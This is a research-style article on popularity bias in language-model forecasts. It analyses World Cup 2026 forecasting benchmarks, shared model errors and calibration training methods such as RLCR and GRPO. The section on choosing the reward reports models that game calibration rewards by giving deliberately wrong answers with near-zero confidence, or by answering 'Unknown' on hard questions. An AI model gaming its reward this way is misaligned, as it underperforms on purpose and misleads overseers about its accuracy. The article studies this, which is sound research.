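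A short list can be costly even if every forecast behind it is right. If someone divides their money equally among *n* shares, each with volatility σ and a correlation of ρ with the others, the volatility of the whole portfolio is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

GPT-4o named an average of 3.5 shares per reply. If each share has a typical volatility of 30% and the correlation between shares is 0.3, a portfolio of four has a volatility of about 21%, compared with about 16% for a portfolio of hundreds. An investor who holds only the four takes on about a quarter more risk without a higher expected return. The extra risk is probably larger if two of the four are Apple and Microsoft, whose shares tend to move together.

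## Do forecasts overrate famous contenders?

Sports matches and elections are better than shares for testing popularity bias, because the results arrive within weeks or months and betting odds show beforehand roughly how likely each contender is to win. The favourite is the contender most likely to win according to betting or prediction markets, and may not be the most famous. Favourites win more often than their rivals, so a model that usually backs them is not biased for doing so. A model with popularity bias would give the more famous of two contenders with the same odds a higher probability of winning.

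Researchers tested language models extensively on the 2026 football World Cup but did not measure how famous the teams were. Their results limit how large a bias toward famous teams could be in some conditions but do not show whether it exists.

### Comparing contenders with equal odds

A regression can separate the effect of fame from the effect of being the favourite:

*p* − *y* = *a* + *b* × *F* + *c* × *q* + random error.

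Here *p* is the model's probability that a contender wins, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so *p* − *y* is the model's error. *q* is the market's probability, calculated from the betting odds with the bookmaker's profit margin removed. *F* is the contender's fame relative to its opponent's, for example the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their Wikipedia page views, which rises by 1 each time the ratio doubles. The term in *q* controls for any general tendency to overrate or underrate favourites. If *b* is positive, the model overrates famous contenders compared with others at the same odds.

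Suppose the market gives team A a 50% chance of beating team B, and team C the same chance of beating team D. A has eight times as many page views as B, and C has an eighth as many as D, so *F* is 3 for A and −3 for C. A model that ignored fame would give A and C the same chance. If another model gives A 56% and C 44%, and such teams win half the time, its errors differ by 12 points over six doublings of relative fame. Its *b* is therefore 0.02, or two percentage points per doubling. A model that gave both teams 56% would be too optimistic about both, but its *b* would be zero.

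The page views must come from before the forecast. Winning makes a contender more famous, so later page views would make famous contenders seem to win more often than the model expected, which would hide any bias toward them. Search engines cause a similar problem in backtests, where researchers ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a search for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results still prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

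Single results are also very noisy. If a team has a 50% chance of winning, even a perfect forecast misses by 50 points. The standard error of *b* is roughly

σ / (*s*√*n*),

where σ is the typical size of the random error, *s* is the standard deviation of *F* among contenders with similar odds, and *n* is the number of matches. With σ = 0.45, *s* = 2 and the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, the standard error is 0.022, so a bias of 0.02 would disappear in the noise. Finding it would take at least 500 matches.

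Comparing the model with the market instead of the result removes most of this noise. The left side of the regression becomes *p* − *q*. But this version assumes that the market's odds for famous teams are accurate. If supporters bet on famous teams out of loyalty, the odds may overstate those teams' chances, and a model that copied the odds would pass the test while overrating the teams.

### Picking winners at the 2026 World Cup

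In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict every match of the World Cup before kick-off, so that the models could not remember or look up the results. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models, all with web search. On average they predicted 63.9% of results correctly, counting a win, draw or loss after 90 minutes. Always backing the bookmaker's favourite would have scored 64.4%. Only Claude did better, by two matches.

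Each model picked the bookmaker's favourite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches. In the other 10 to 15 matches, it mostly predicted a draw (8 to 14 per model), so the models very rarely picked the underdog to win. The prompts included a betting line that showed which side the bookmaker favoured, so some of this agreement is unsurprising.

Single picks like these are a poor way to detect a fame effect. If a model raises a famous team's chances from 60% to 66%, its pick stays the same. A bias of that size would change the predicted winner only in nearly even matches.

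The bookmaker's favourite was not always the more famous side either. In one semi-final it was England, which was playing Argentina, the reigning champion. The favourites lost both semi-finals, and only one of the six models' 12 semi-final predictions was right. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy in the later rounds to closer matches rather than a lack of information, because the information about the teams was richest by then.

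### Probabilities that follow the odds

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok for the probabilities of a win, draw and loss in each match, which are more useful for this purpose. They also let each model place a virtual bet of up to $100. The four models had the same top pick in 92% of matches.

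The paper lists eight matches that all four models got wrong, including Brazil's loss to Norway and the United States' loss to Belgium, and reports that the models picked the favourite every time. The list probably covers only the knockout stage, since all its examples come from there. Over the whole tournament, GPT-5.5 was wrong 33 times and the models disagreed on only eight matches, so all four must have been wrong together at least 25 times.

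The shared misses are not evidence of popularity bias, because forecasters who nearly always back the favourite will have backed it in nearly all the misses they share. One of the eight misses was Spain's win over France, and both teams are famous.

After each match, the researchers told the models the score and asked which factor they had overweighted. One model had given Brazil a 55% chance against Norway, and afterwards blamed Brazil's "overall squad depth and pedigree". Across all wrong picks, 40% of these explanations mentioned the favourite's squad quality. This is weak evidence that the models relied on reputation, because there are few other factors to name after a favourite fails. The result of one match also can't show whether 55% was too high, which depends on the odds.

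The comparison with the odds is more informative. Each model's probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. If the market's probabilities had a standard deviation of about 25 points, which is plausible for a tournament with many mismatches, the models' probabilities were typically only 4 to 6 points away from the line that best fits the odds. Fame is only one possible cause of that scatter, but even if it explained all of it, *b* could be no larger than about 0.02 to 0.03, again taking *s* as 2.

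The small scatter also makes the market version of the test precise. With σ at 0.05, the standard error of *b* falls to about 0.0025, so the test would easily detect a bias of 0.02. Ding and colleagues have published the probabilities and odds for all 104 matches, so anyone could run the regression after adding page views for the 48 teams.

Some evidence suggests that models don't overrate favourites in general. In one tournament, the models' top picks won more often than the models expected, and teams to which the market gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time. The tournament had few upsets, so luck may explain much of this. Claude placed 58% of its bets against the market's most likely result, often on draws and underdogs, and lost 18% of the money it staked. But a model could underrate favourites in general and still prefer the more famous of two teams with equal odds.

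### Forecasting without web search

A model that can look up the odds has little need to go by a team's reputation. Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, tested seven models on all 104 matches both with and without web search. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score,

(*p*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *y*₂)² + (*p*₃ − *y*₃)²,

which adds up the squared errors for a home win, a draw and an away win. A perfect forecast scores 0 and equal probabilities score 0.667. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it really believes.

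A day before kick-off, the models averaged 0.535 without search and 0.512 with it, an improvement of 0.023 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.040). This difference probably understates how much searching can help, because the models used the search tool in only 84.5% of the cases where they had it.

With search, the models' explanations mentioned betting odds 60 percentage points more often and recent form 68 points more often. Either could account for the better forecasts. The improvement is consistent with models relying on reputation when they lack newer information, but better information about injuries would produce the same result.

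The two sets of forecasts would allow a cleaner test, because comparing them avoids the noise in match results. For each match, researchers could subtract a model's probability with search from its probability without search and check whether the difference rises with the team's fame. A positive link would show that the models rely more on fame without search, though they may also have outdated information about famous teams that have declined since their training.

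Schröder and colleagues also asked about the tournament as a whole before it began. They used 28 set-ups, combining seven models, with and without search, and two forms of prompt. All 28 chose Portugal to win Group K, but Colombia won it. Portugal is a well-known team, so this may be a case of fame exceeding merit. However, all 28 set-ups were right in ten of the other eleven groups, and 26 were right in the last one. If each group's favourite had a 70% chance of winning, three or four of the twelve would normally fail, so one shared mistake is fewer than expected. The 28 answers about Group K also depend on a single event.

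The picks for champion are also hard to interpret. Eighteen of the 28 set-ups chose France and five chose Spain, which won. In a separate project, *AI World Cup 2026* (Shianifar and Faiud, 2026), ten AI assistants each predicted the entire tournament in advance. Four chose Brazil, three France, two Argentina and one Spain. Brazil has won more World Cups than any other country, so a bias towards famous teams could well favour it. But whether four picks out of ten are too many depends on the odds before the tournament. Picks also exaggerate small differences, since a model that gives Brazil a 16% chance and Spain 15% will choose Brazil every time.

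Anyone combining these datasets should check the recorded results first. Always backing the favourite scores 68.3% with the odds Ding and colleagues used and 63.5% with those Schröder and colleagues used. Different odds explain some of the gap, but the recorded results may differ too. Wang and colleagues count 27 draws after 90 minutes, while Schröder and colleagues report a draw rate of 27.9%, which implies 29.

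### Do models make the same mistakes?

Averaging forecasts from several models won't remove the bias if they all overrate the same famous contenders. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) argues that models do share their errors, to the point of acting as a single forecaster with some noise. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus whose outcomes were already settled. Spiro calculated each error as the probability minus the outcome. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77.

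The shared outcome could produce most of that correlation. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% has a negative error, and when it doesn't, every forecast above zero has a positive one. Suppose two programs each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 1/4 and each random probability has a variance of 1/12, so their errors have a correlation of

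(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75.

Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Spiro's published figures imply that two models' forecasts typically differed by 24 to 29 percentage points, even after adjusting for differences in their average optimism.

The newer models that forecast the World Cup agreed much more closely. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943, and averaging all seven models improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with a typical single model. The models agreed about as closely without web search as with it, so the agreement did not come simply from reading the same pages. But accurate forecasters would also agree, so a high correlation between forecasts does not by itself show a shared bias. A shared popularity bias would make several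 models depart from the market in favour of the same famous teams, so the quantity to correlate across models is *p* − *q*.

Spiro also examined whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions, the study compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but mainly because the models' forecasts and the crowd's later ones were both closer to the outcome. When the analysis controlled for the outcome, the crowd moved 0.23 points towards the models for every 10 points between them, with a 95% interval of −0.27 to 0.73.

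Spiro warns that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The interval still rules out heavy copying, but only for the first few months. The models in the study were not yet out then, so people could not have consulted them. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models to consult.

People can also influence models through the training text. Before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the chances of events in technology by 25 points on average, and so did the models. Across five subjects, the crowd's errors and the models' errors had a correlation of 0.87, but five subjects are too few to rely on. If models do learn people's biases, comparing them with human forecasters could miss a popularity bias that both have.

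### When the news is in the prompt

News coverage makes some contenders and events briefly famous, and much of that coverage is speculation. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on 150 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, first without news and then with up to ten news extracts from before the question's date. The table shows their average accuracy.

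| Subject | Without news | With news | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% | +12 |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | +7 |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | −5 |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | −14 |

News raised accuracy in some subjects and lowered it in others, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 62.2%. Each subject had 25 questions, so a 12-point change for one model amounts to only three answers. The differences between subjects could easily shift with new questions.

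Without news, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It changed its answer after reading headlines that said such tariffs were likely. In another case, reports of record highs led a model to predict that the S&P 500 index would pass a level it didn't reach. Both times, the model erred because it treated heavy coverage of a possible event as evidence that it would happen.

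A third error came from salience. The model was asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, it correctly identified the programme and answered correctly. The news extracts were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and dominates search results. Given these extracts, the model answered a question about the trucking show instead and got it wrong. A forecast about a little-known contender who shares a name with a famous one could go wrong in the same way.

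The paper also reports Brier scores, but they are unreliable. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet it scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is the worst. At that accuracy, a model that always gives its chosen answer a probability of at least 50% can score no worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.34. This probably happened because the models used the confidence figure inconsistently. In one example, an answer of no has a confidence of 0.34, apparently the chance of a yes, while in another it has 0.85, apparently the chance of a no.

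The regression needs a separate term for recent coverage. A contender can be in the news every day for a month without having been prominent in the training text, and the two kinds of fame may affect a model differently.

### What good scores leave open

The models in some of these studies are well behind the best AI forecasters of late 2026, which are about as good as the best people. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to both people and AI systems. Humans took the top two places in the contest before the summer one, and an AI system came third (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). By 20 August a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September AI systems finished first and second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

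Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that it was 0.26 by summer, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that, on another test, models have probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

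The leading AI forecasting systems are usually specialised ones built by start-ups. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how well AI forecasters' success carries over to less conventional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

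High accuracy doesn't exclude a popularity bias, because even a substantial bias costs very little. If the true chances of the three results of a match are *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the expected Brier score is

the sum of (*p*ₖ − *t*ₖ)² + the sum of *t*ₖ(1 − *t*ₖ).

Only the first sum depends on the forecast. Suppose a model shifts six percentage points of probability from the less famous team to the more famous one in half of all matches, and is otherwise perfect. Its score worsens by 2 × 0.06², or 0.0072, in each affected match, and by 0.0036 on average across all matches. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, the best model beat the closing odds by 0.001, with a 95% interval from 0.006 worse to 0.008 better. A worsening of 0.0036 would fit within that interval.

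A poor overall score doesn't show that a forecaster favours the famous either. The forecaster may know little, or be overconfident about everyone. Some developers train models on the outcomes of past questions. If this training improves a model's overall score, any bias towards the famous could still have grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

Good scores may also depend on other people's forecasts. Paleka and colleagues point out that many test questions come from prediction markets, so a model can find the human forecasts in its training data or through a search. A model that copies a good market will look accurate and show little of its own bias. It may do much worse on a question nobody has bet on, such as which of two local candidates will win a council seat, because it has no market price to correct its impression of the names.

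Forecasting questions tend to concern prominent subjects. Paleka and colleagues note that forecasting platforms favour topics that keen forecasters find interesting, and that questions written from news reports over-represent events that actually happened. When a test includes few obscure contenders, it is hard to detect whether a model underrates them. In the spring tournament, the bots did worst against the professionals on multiple-choice questions, where several named options may compete, but there were only nine such questions.

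### Elections and awards

Fame is harder to separate from merit in an election than in a football match, because voters are more likely to choose a candidate they have heard of. Award juries and party members choosing a leader may do the same. A model should therefore give well-known candidates better chances, and it would be biased only to the extent that it overstates those chances.

None of the studies above scores political or sports forecasts by the contenders' fame. Suitable political forecasts are becoming available. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies side by side, together with the AI systems' reasoning. For questions about named candidates, researchers could add each candidate's page views from before the forecast and check whether the AI systems gave better-known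 candidates higher chances than the human forecasters did.

As with the drug recommendations, the questions should list all the candidates, so that a model can't leave out an obscure one just because it failed to recall the name.

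## Does calibration training remove the bias?

Developers can train a language model to state accurate probabilities by scoring its forecasts and answers against the truth. A model loses a little reward each time it overrates a famous contender, but this training won't necessarily remove the bias, because a model can be perfectly calibrated overall and still overrate the famous and underrate the obscure.

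Suppose a model is asked whether each of 200 contenders will win, and it gives every one a 70% chance. Half of the contenders are famous, and 60 of those 100 win. The other half are obscure, and 80 of those 100 win. Since 140 of the 200 win, or 70%, the model's forecasts are calibrated overall, but they overrate the famous contenders by ten percentage points and underrate the obscure ones by ten.

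### Which scores detect the error?

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated probability, usually ten, and compare each bin's average probability with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = the sum over bins of (*n*_b / *N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average stated probability in bin *b*|.

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. All 200 forecasts in the example fall into the same bin, and the bin's average is correct, so the ECE is 0. Group calibration requires the same agreement within each group. The ECE is 0.10 for the famous contenders alone and 0.10 for the obscure ones alone.

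The Brier score does penalize the error, but only slightly. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *y*)², half the value given by the version in the previous section. The model scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it gave the famous contenders 60% and the obscure ones 80%, it would score 0.20. The gain of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point error, so it shrinks quickly as the bias shrinks. Reducing the error from ten points to five improves the score by 0.0075, and removing the other five improves it by only 0.0025.

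The gain is even smaller if obscure contenders are rare. Suppose only 5% of the questions are about them, and the model gives every contender a 61% chance, which is again right on average. It now underrates the obscure contenders by 19 points, but correcting the forecasts for both groups would improve its Brier score by only 0.0019.

A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, and correcting its probabilities for the two groups would raise its score to 0.62.

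### Rescaling keeps the order

The simplest way to improve calibration is to adjust the model's probabilities without changing the model itself. If answers given at 90% turn out right 75% of the time, a fitted function turns 90% into 75%. These functions are increasing, so they keep the probabilities in the same order. If a model gives a famous candidate 45% and an obscure rival 40%, rescaling might change these to 38% and 33%, but the famous candidate still comes first. Rescaling also does nothing in the example above, because both groups start at 70% and any single function gives them the same new probability.

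*Popular but Wrong* shows the effect on real answers. Six models named the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players, and the researchers rescaled the models' confidence in several ways.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Platt scaling (a fitted S-shaped curve) | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.839 |
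| Isotonic regression (any curve that never falls) | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Small neural network, given confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| The same network, also given a co-occurrence count | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

The first three adjustments removed most of the calibration error and left the AUROC almost unchanged. The AUROC rose only when the network also received the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer. According to the paper's abstract, such popularity signals cut the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254, but isotonic regression cut it to 0.305 without them.

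The improvement in AUROC shows that the models' original confidence gave co-occurrence the wrong weight, but not that the weight was too high. Right answers had much higher co-occurrence counts than wrong ones, so the models may have relied on co-occurrence too little. Adding the answer's own popularity helped less than adding co-occurrence. When the researchers used a cut-off to label answers as right or wrong, 77.1% of the labels were correct with confidence alone, 78.7% with popularity added and 82.6% with co-occurrence added instead.

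The link between fame and misplaced confidence also varied by subject. After controlling for the other signals, five of the six models were more confident in wrong answers about films when they named a more popular director. For basketball players' birthplaces, two of the three models tested were slightly less confident when they named a more popular city.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can go further than rescaling, because it can change the answer as well as the probability. The best-known method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. It repeats four steps:

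1. The model writes several replies to a question, each with some reasoning, an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1.
2. Software checks each answer and sets *z* to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each reply receives a reward of *z* − (*q* − *z*)².
4. The training makes replies with above-average rewards for that question more likely and the others less likely.

A right answer given with 70% confidence earns 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.49. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out to

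*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the model states the true probability, and the first is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Suppose a famous name has a 40% chance of being the right answer and an obscure one has 45%. The highest average reward is 0.16 for the famous name and 0.2025 for the obscure one, so the model can get more reward by switching to the obscure name.

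Damani and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage, after removing some of the relevant passages. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
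| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

AUROC also rose under RLCR, so the method did more than lower all the confidence figures. But the calibration error was seven times as large on the other sets as on HotpotQA. A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question can therefore be badly calibrated on another, and questions about obscure people may differ enough from the training questions for this to happen. However, *CALIBER* (2026) reports that a related method, trained on mathematics, also improved calibration on trivia and science questions without pushing every confidence figure towards the average.

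### Learning from events that have already happened

Forecasting models can learn in the same way from past events that happened after their original training. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built such a training set from about 248,000 news articles. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another discarded unclear questions, chose the best one from each article and removed hints that gave away the answer. This left about 52,000 questions, and most of the answers are names of people or places.

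During training, the forecaster read older articles retrieved by a search, then gave its best guess and a probability. The researchers combined a reward for accuracy with a Brier-type score identical to the RLCR reward. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, while using the Brier-type score alone made the model explore less on hard questions. With both, a model with 8 billion parameters became competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration.

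Training on questions drawn from the news can also lead a model to give fame the wrong weight. Everyone named as an answer was in the news, usually for winning or being appointed to something. If well-known people are the right answer more often in these questions than in the ones users later ask, a model that learns the training questions perfectly will still overrate the famous when it answers users. Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward accurate probabilities only for the questions in the training set.

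In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket and let it search for its own evidence. They asked about each event at several dates, and the model could find only articles from before each date. Training improved its Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one test set, where giving every outcome an equal chance would score 0.771, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. The model found better evidence and also drew better probabilities from it. Better searches could make a model rely less on reputation, but Ye and colleagues did not split the results by how famous the contenders were.

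### A detail that can preserve the bias

One common training method, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for its group and then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that, with large groups, this division changes the probabilities that training aims for. If outcome *k* has a true probability *t*ₖ, the new target is proportional to

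*t*ₖ / σₖ,

where σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome *k* happens.

For a contest between two sides, this has an awkward consequence. Suppose a model's forecasts for the famous side vary slightly around an average of *m*, and the reward is the negative Brier score. Then σ is roughly proportional to 1 − *m* if the famous side wins and to *m* if it loses. If *t* is its true chance of winning, the target becomes

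odds = [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [*m* / (1 − *m*)].

In an even match the first factor is 1, so the target is *m*, the model's existing forecast. A model that gives the famous side 56% when the true chance is 50% would therefore get no correction. When the true chance and the forecast are both 60%, the target is 69%, so the training would also make the model too confident in favourites.

Ye and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues both left out the division, which makes the true probability the target again. In the *AlphaBet* experiments, keeping the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the top pick was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

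### Choosing the reward

Many scoring rules are proper, which means that in theory a forecaster scores best by giving its honest probabilities. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained with different proper rules forecast the same way. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different rule each time, and tested each trained version on 965 other questions.

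| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses errors at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Four of the five rules cut the calibration error by about half or more, but AUROC rose by less than 0.03 under all of them. The small differences between the rules are unreliable because the main comparison used only one training run for each. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs, the small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

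Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. They therefore seem to have learned, in part, that most events people ask about don't happen. A model can apply that lesson by lowering its probabilities for famous and obscure contenders equally, which leaves the gap between them. A program that answered 28.5% every time would have an ECE of 0 on this test, better than any of the trained models, though its Brier score would be 0.204.

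The training set is also small for this purpose. In the 200-question example, it would take about 320 questions for the corrected forecasts' advantage in Brier score to reach twice its standard error. If the bias were two points in each direction instead of ten, it would take more than 8,000.

A badly chosen reward can do more harm than none. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that some rewards taught a small model to give wrong answers deliberately, with confidence close to zero. With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell to almost zero, because a model can avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it.

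Doubling the penalty in the RLCR reward made the model less accurate. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected reward of at most *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA, its accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% for a model rewarded only for right answers. The ordinary RLCR reward did not cause a similar drop.

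Models know less about obscure people, so questions about such people would tend to fall below the 50% line. A model trained with the doubled penalty could learn to answer "Unknown" to those questions while still attempting the ones about famous people, and its confidence figures would look excellent.

### Better calibrated but no more discerning

Other studies suggest that calibration can improve without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's replies had a confidence below 0.5, even though many were wrong. Training can only reward confidence values that the model writes, so it rarely reinforced low ones. It mostly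 moved the model between a few values it already used often, until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

After the training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. If questions about obscure entities are harder, a model like this would be overconfident about them as well.

Wang and colleagues first trained the model on examples with a wide range of confidence figures, which improved both calibration and AUROC under all five reward methods they tried. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes another approach, DCPO, which trains the reasoning and the confidence figure separately because the two goals can pull a model's parameters in different directions.

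AUROC can also fall, though the clearest cases here come from prompting rather than training. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had models play a 50-round game that scored their confidence, then put a record of the game in later prompts and told the models to reason step by step. For OpenAI's o3-mini, ECE improved from 0.101 to 0.087 while AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.684. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern, but the two weaker models in the study improved on both measures, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

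*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compares ways of estimating confidence on PopQA, a set of trivia questions that covers many obscure subjects. On ordinary models, two methods had an average ECE of 0.05 but AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61. Another method, which uses the probability of the answer's own tokens, had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.83. Choosing by ECE would favor the two methods that are worse at separating what a model knows from what it doesn't, even though rescaling could have fixed the other method's ECE.

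### Confidence in popular and obscure items

No published study seems to have compared a model's errors on famous and obscure entities before and after calibration training. PopMCQ reports confidence by popularity, but its questions are built so that very popular options are almost always wrong. The nearest evidence is Ravikumar's *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested four models without any extra training.

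Each model received a user's last 30 purchases, ratings or visits and recommended ten items, with a confidence from 0 to 100. Ravikumar counted a recommendation as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 in every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended items that existed in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%.

Ravikumar also split the users by the popularity of an item held back from their history. For Amazon toys, the ECE was higher among users whose item was less popular:

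| Model | ECE, more popular items | ECE, less popular items |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.331 | 0.496 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.418 | 0.571 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.238 | 0.349 |

For users in the less popular group, 28.2% of Mistral's recommendations existed, compared with 52.1% for other users. Claude's share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%, and both models' confidence hardly changed. However, the overall averages imply that the less popular group had only about 18 of the 300 users, so Claude's drop could be due to chance, though Mistral's is probably too large for that. On Yelp, a directory of local businesses, the differences were much smaller, and Llama's was slightly in the opposite direction.

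The models may also have been rating how good each recommendation was, as Ravikumar thinks, rather than how likely the item was to be in the catalogue. If so, a high rating for a good toy that the catalogue lacks is not really a calibration error.

Even a clean result of this kind would not show that models favour the famous, because being too sure of answers about obscure items is different from rating famous items too highly. The same training might correct one error but not the other. RLCR scores a model's confidence in its own answers, whereas forecasting rewards score the probabilities it assigns to named contenders, so forecasting is the better place to look for popularity bias.

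### How to test it directly

Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing methods. They would collect resolved questions that name all the contenders, record each contender's page views from before the forecast date, and set aside some questions for testing. They would compare three versions of the same model: one without extra training, one with its probabilities rescaled, and one trained with a Brier reward. In their survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) call for comparing the last two with the same data and computing budget. If training only rescales the probabilities, the second and third versions should have similar biases.

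Comparing average errors for famous and obscure contenders would need a large test. If Turtel and colleagues' 965 test questions were divided evenly between the two, the difference between the groups' errors would have a standard error of about three percentage points. The regression from the previous section allows a more precise comparison, because the same event has the same outcome before and after training. Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels it:

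*p*(after) − *p*(before) = *a* + *d* × *F* + *c* × *q* + random error.

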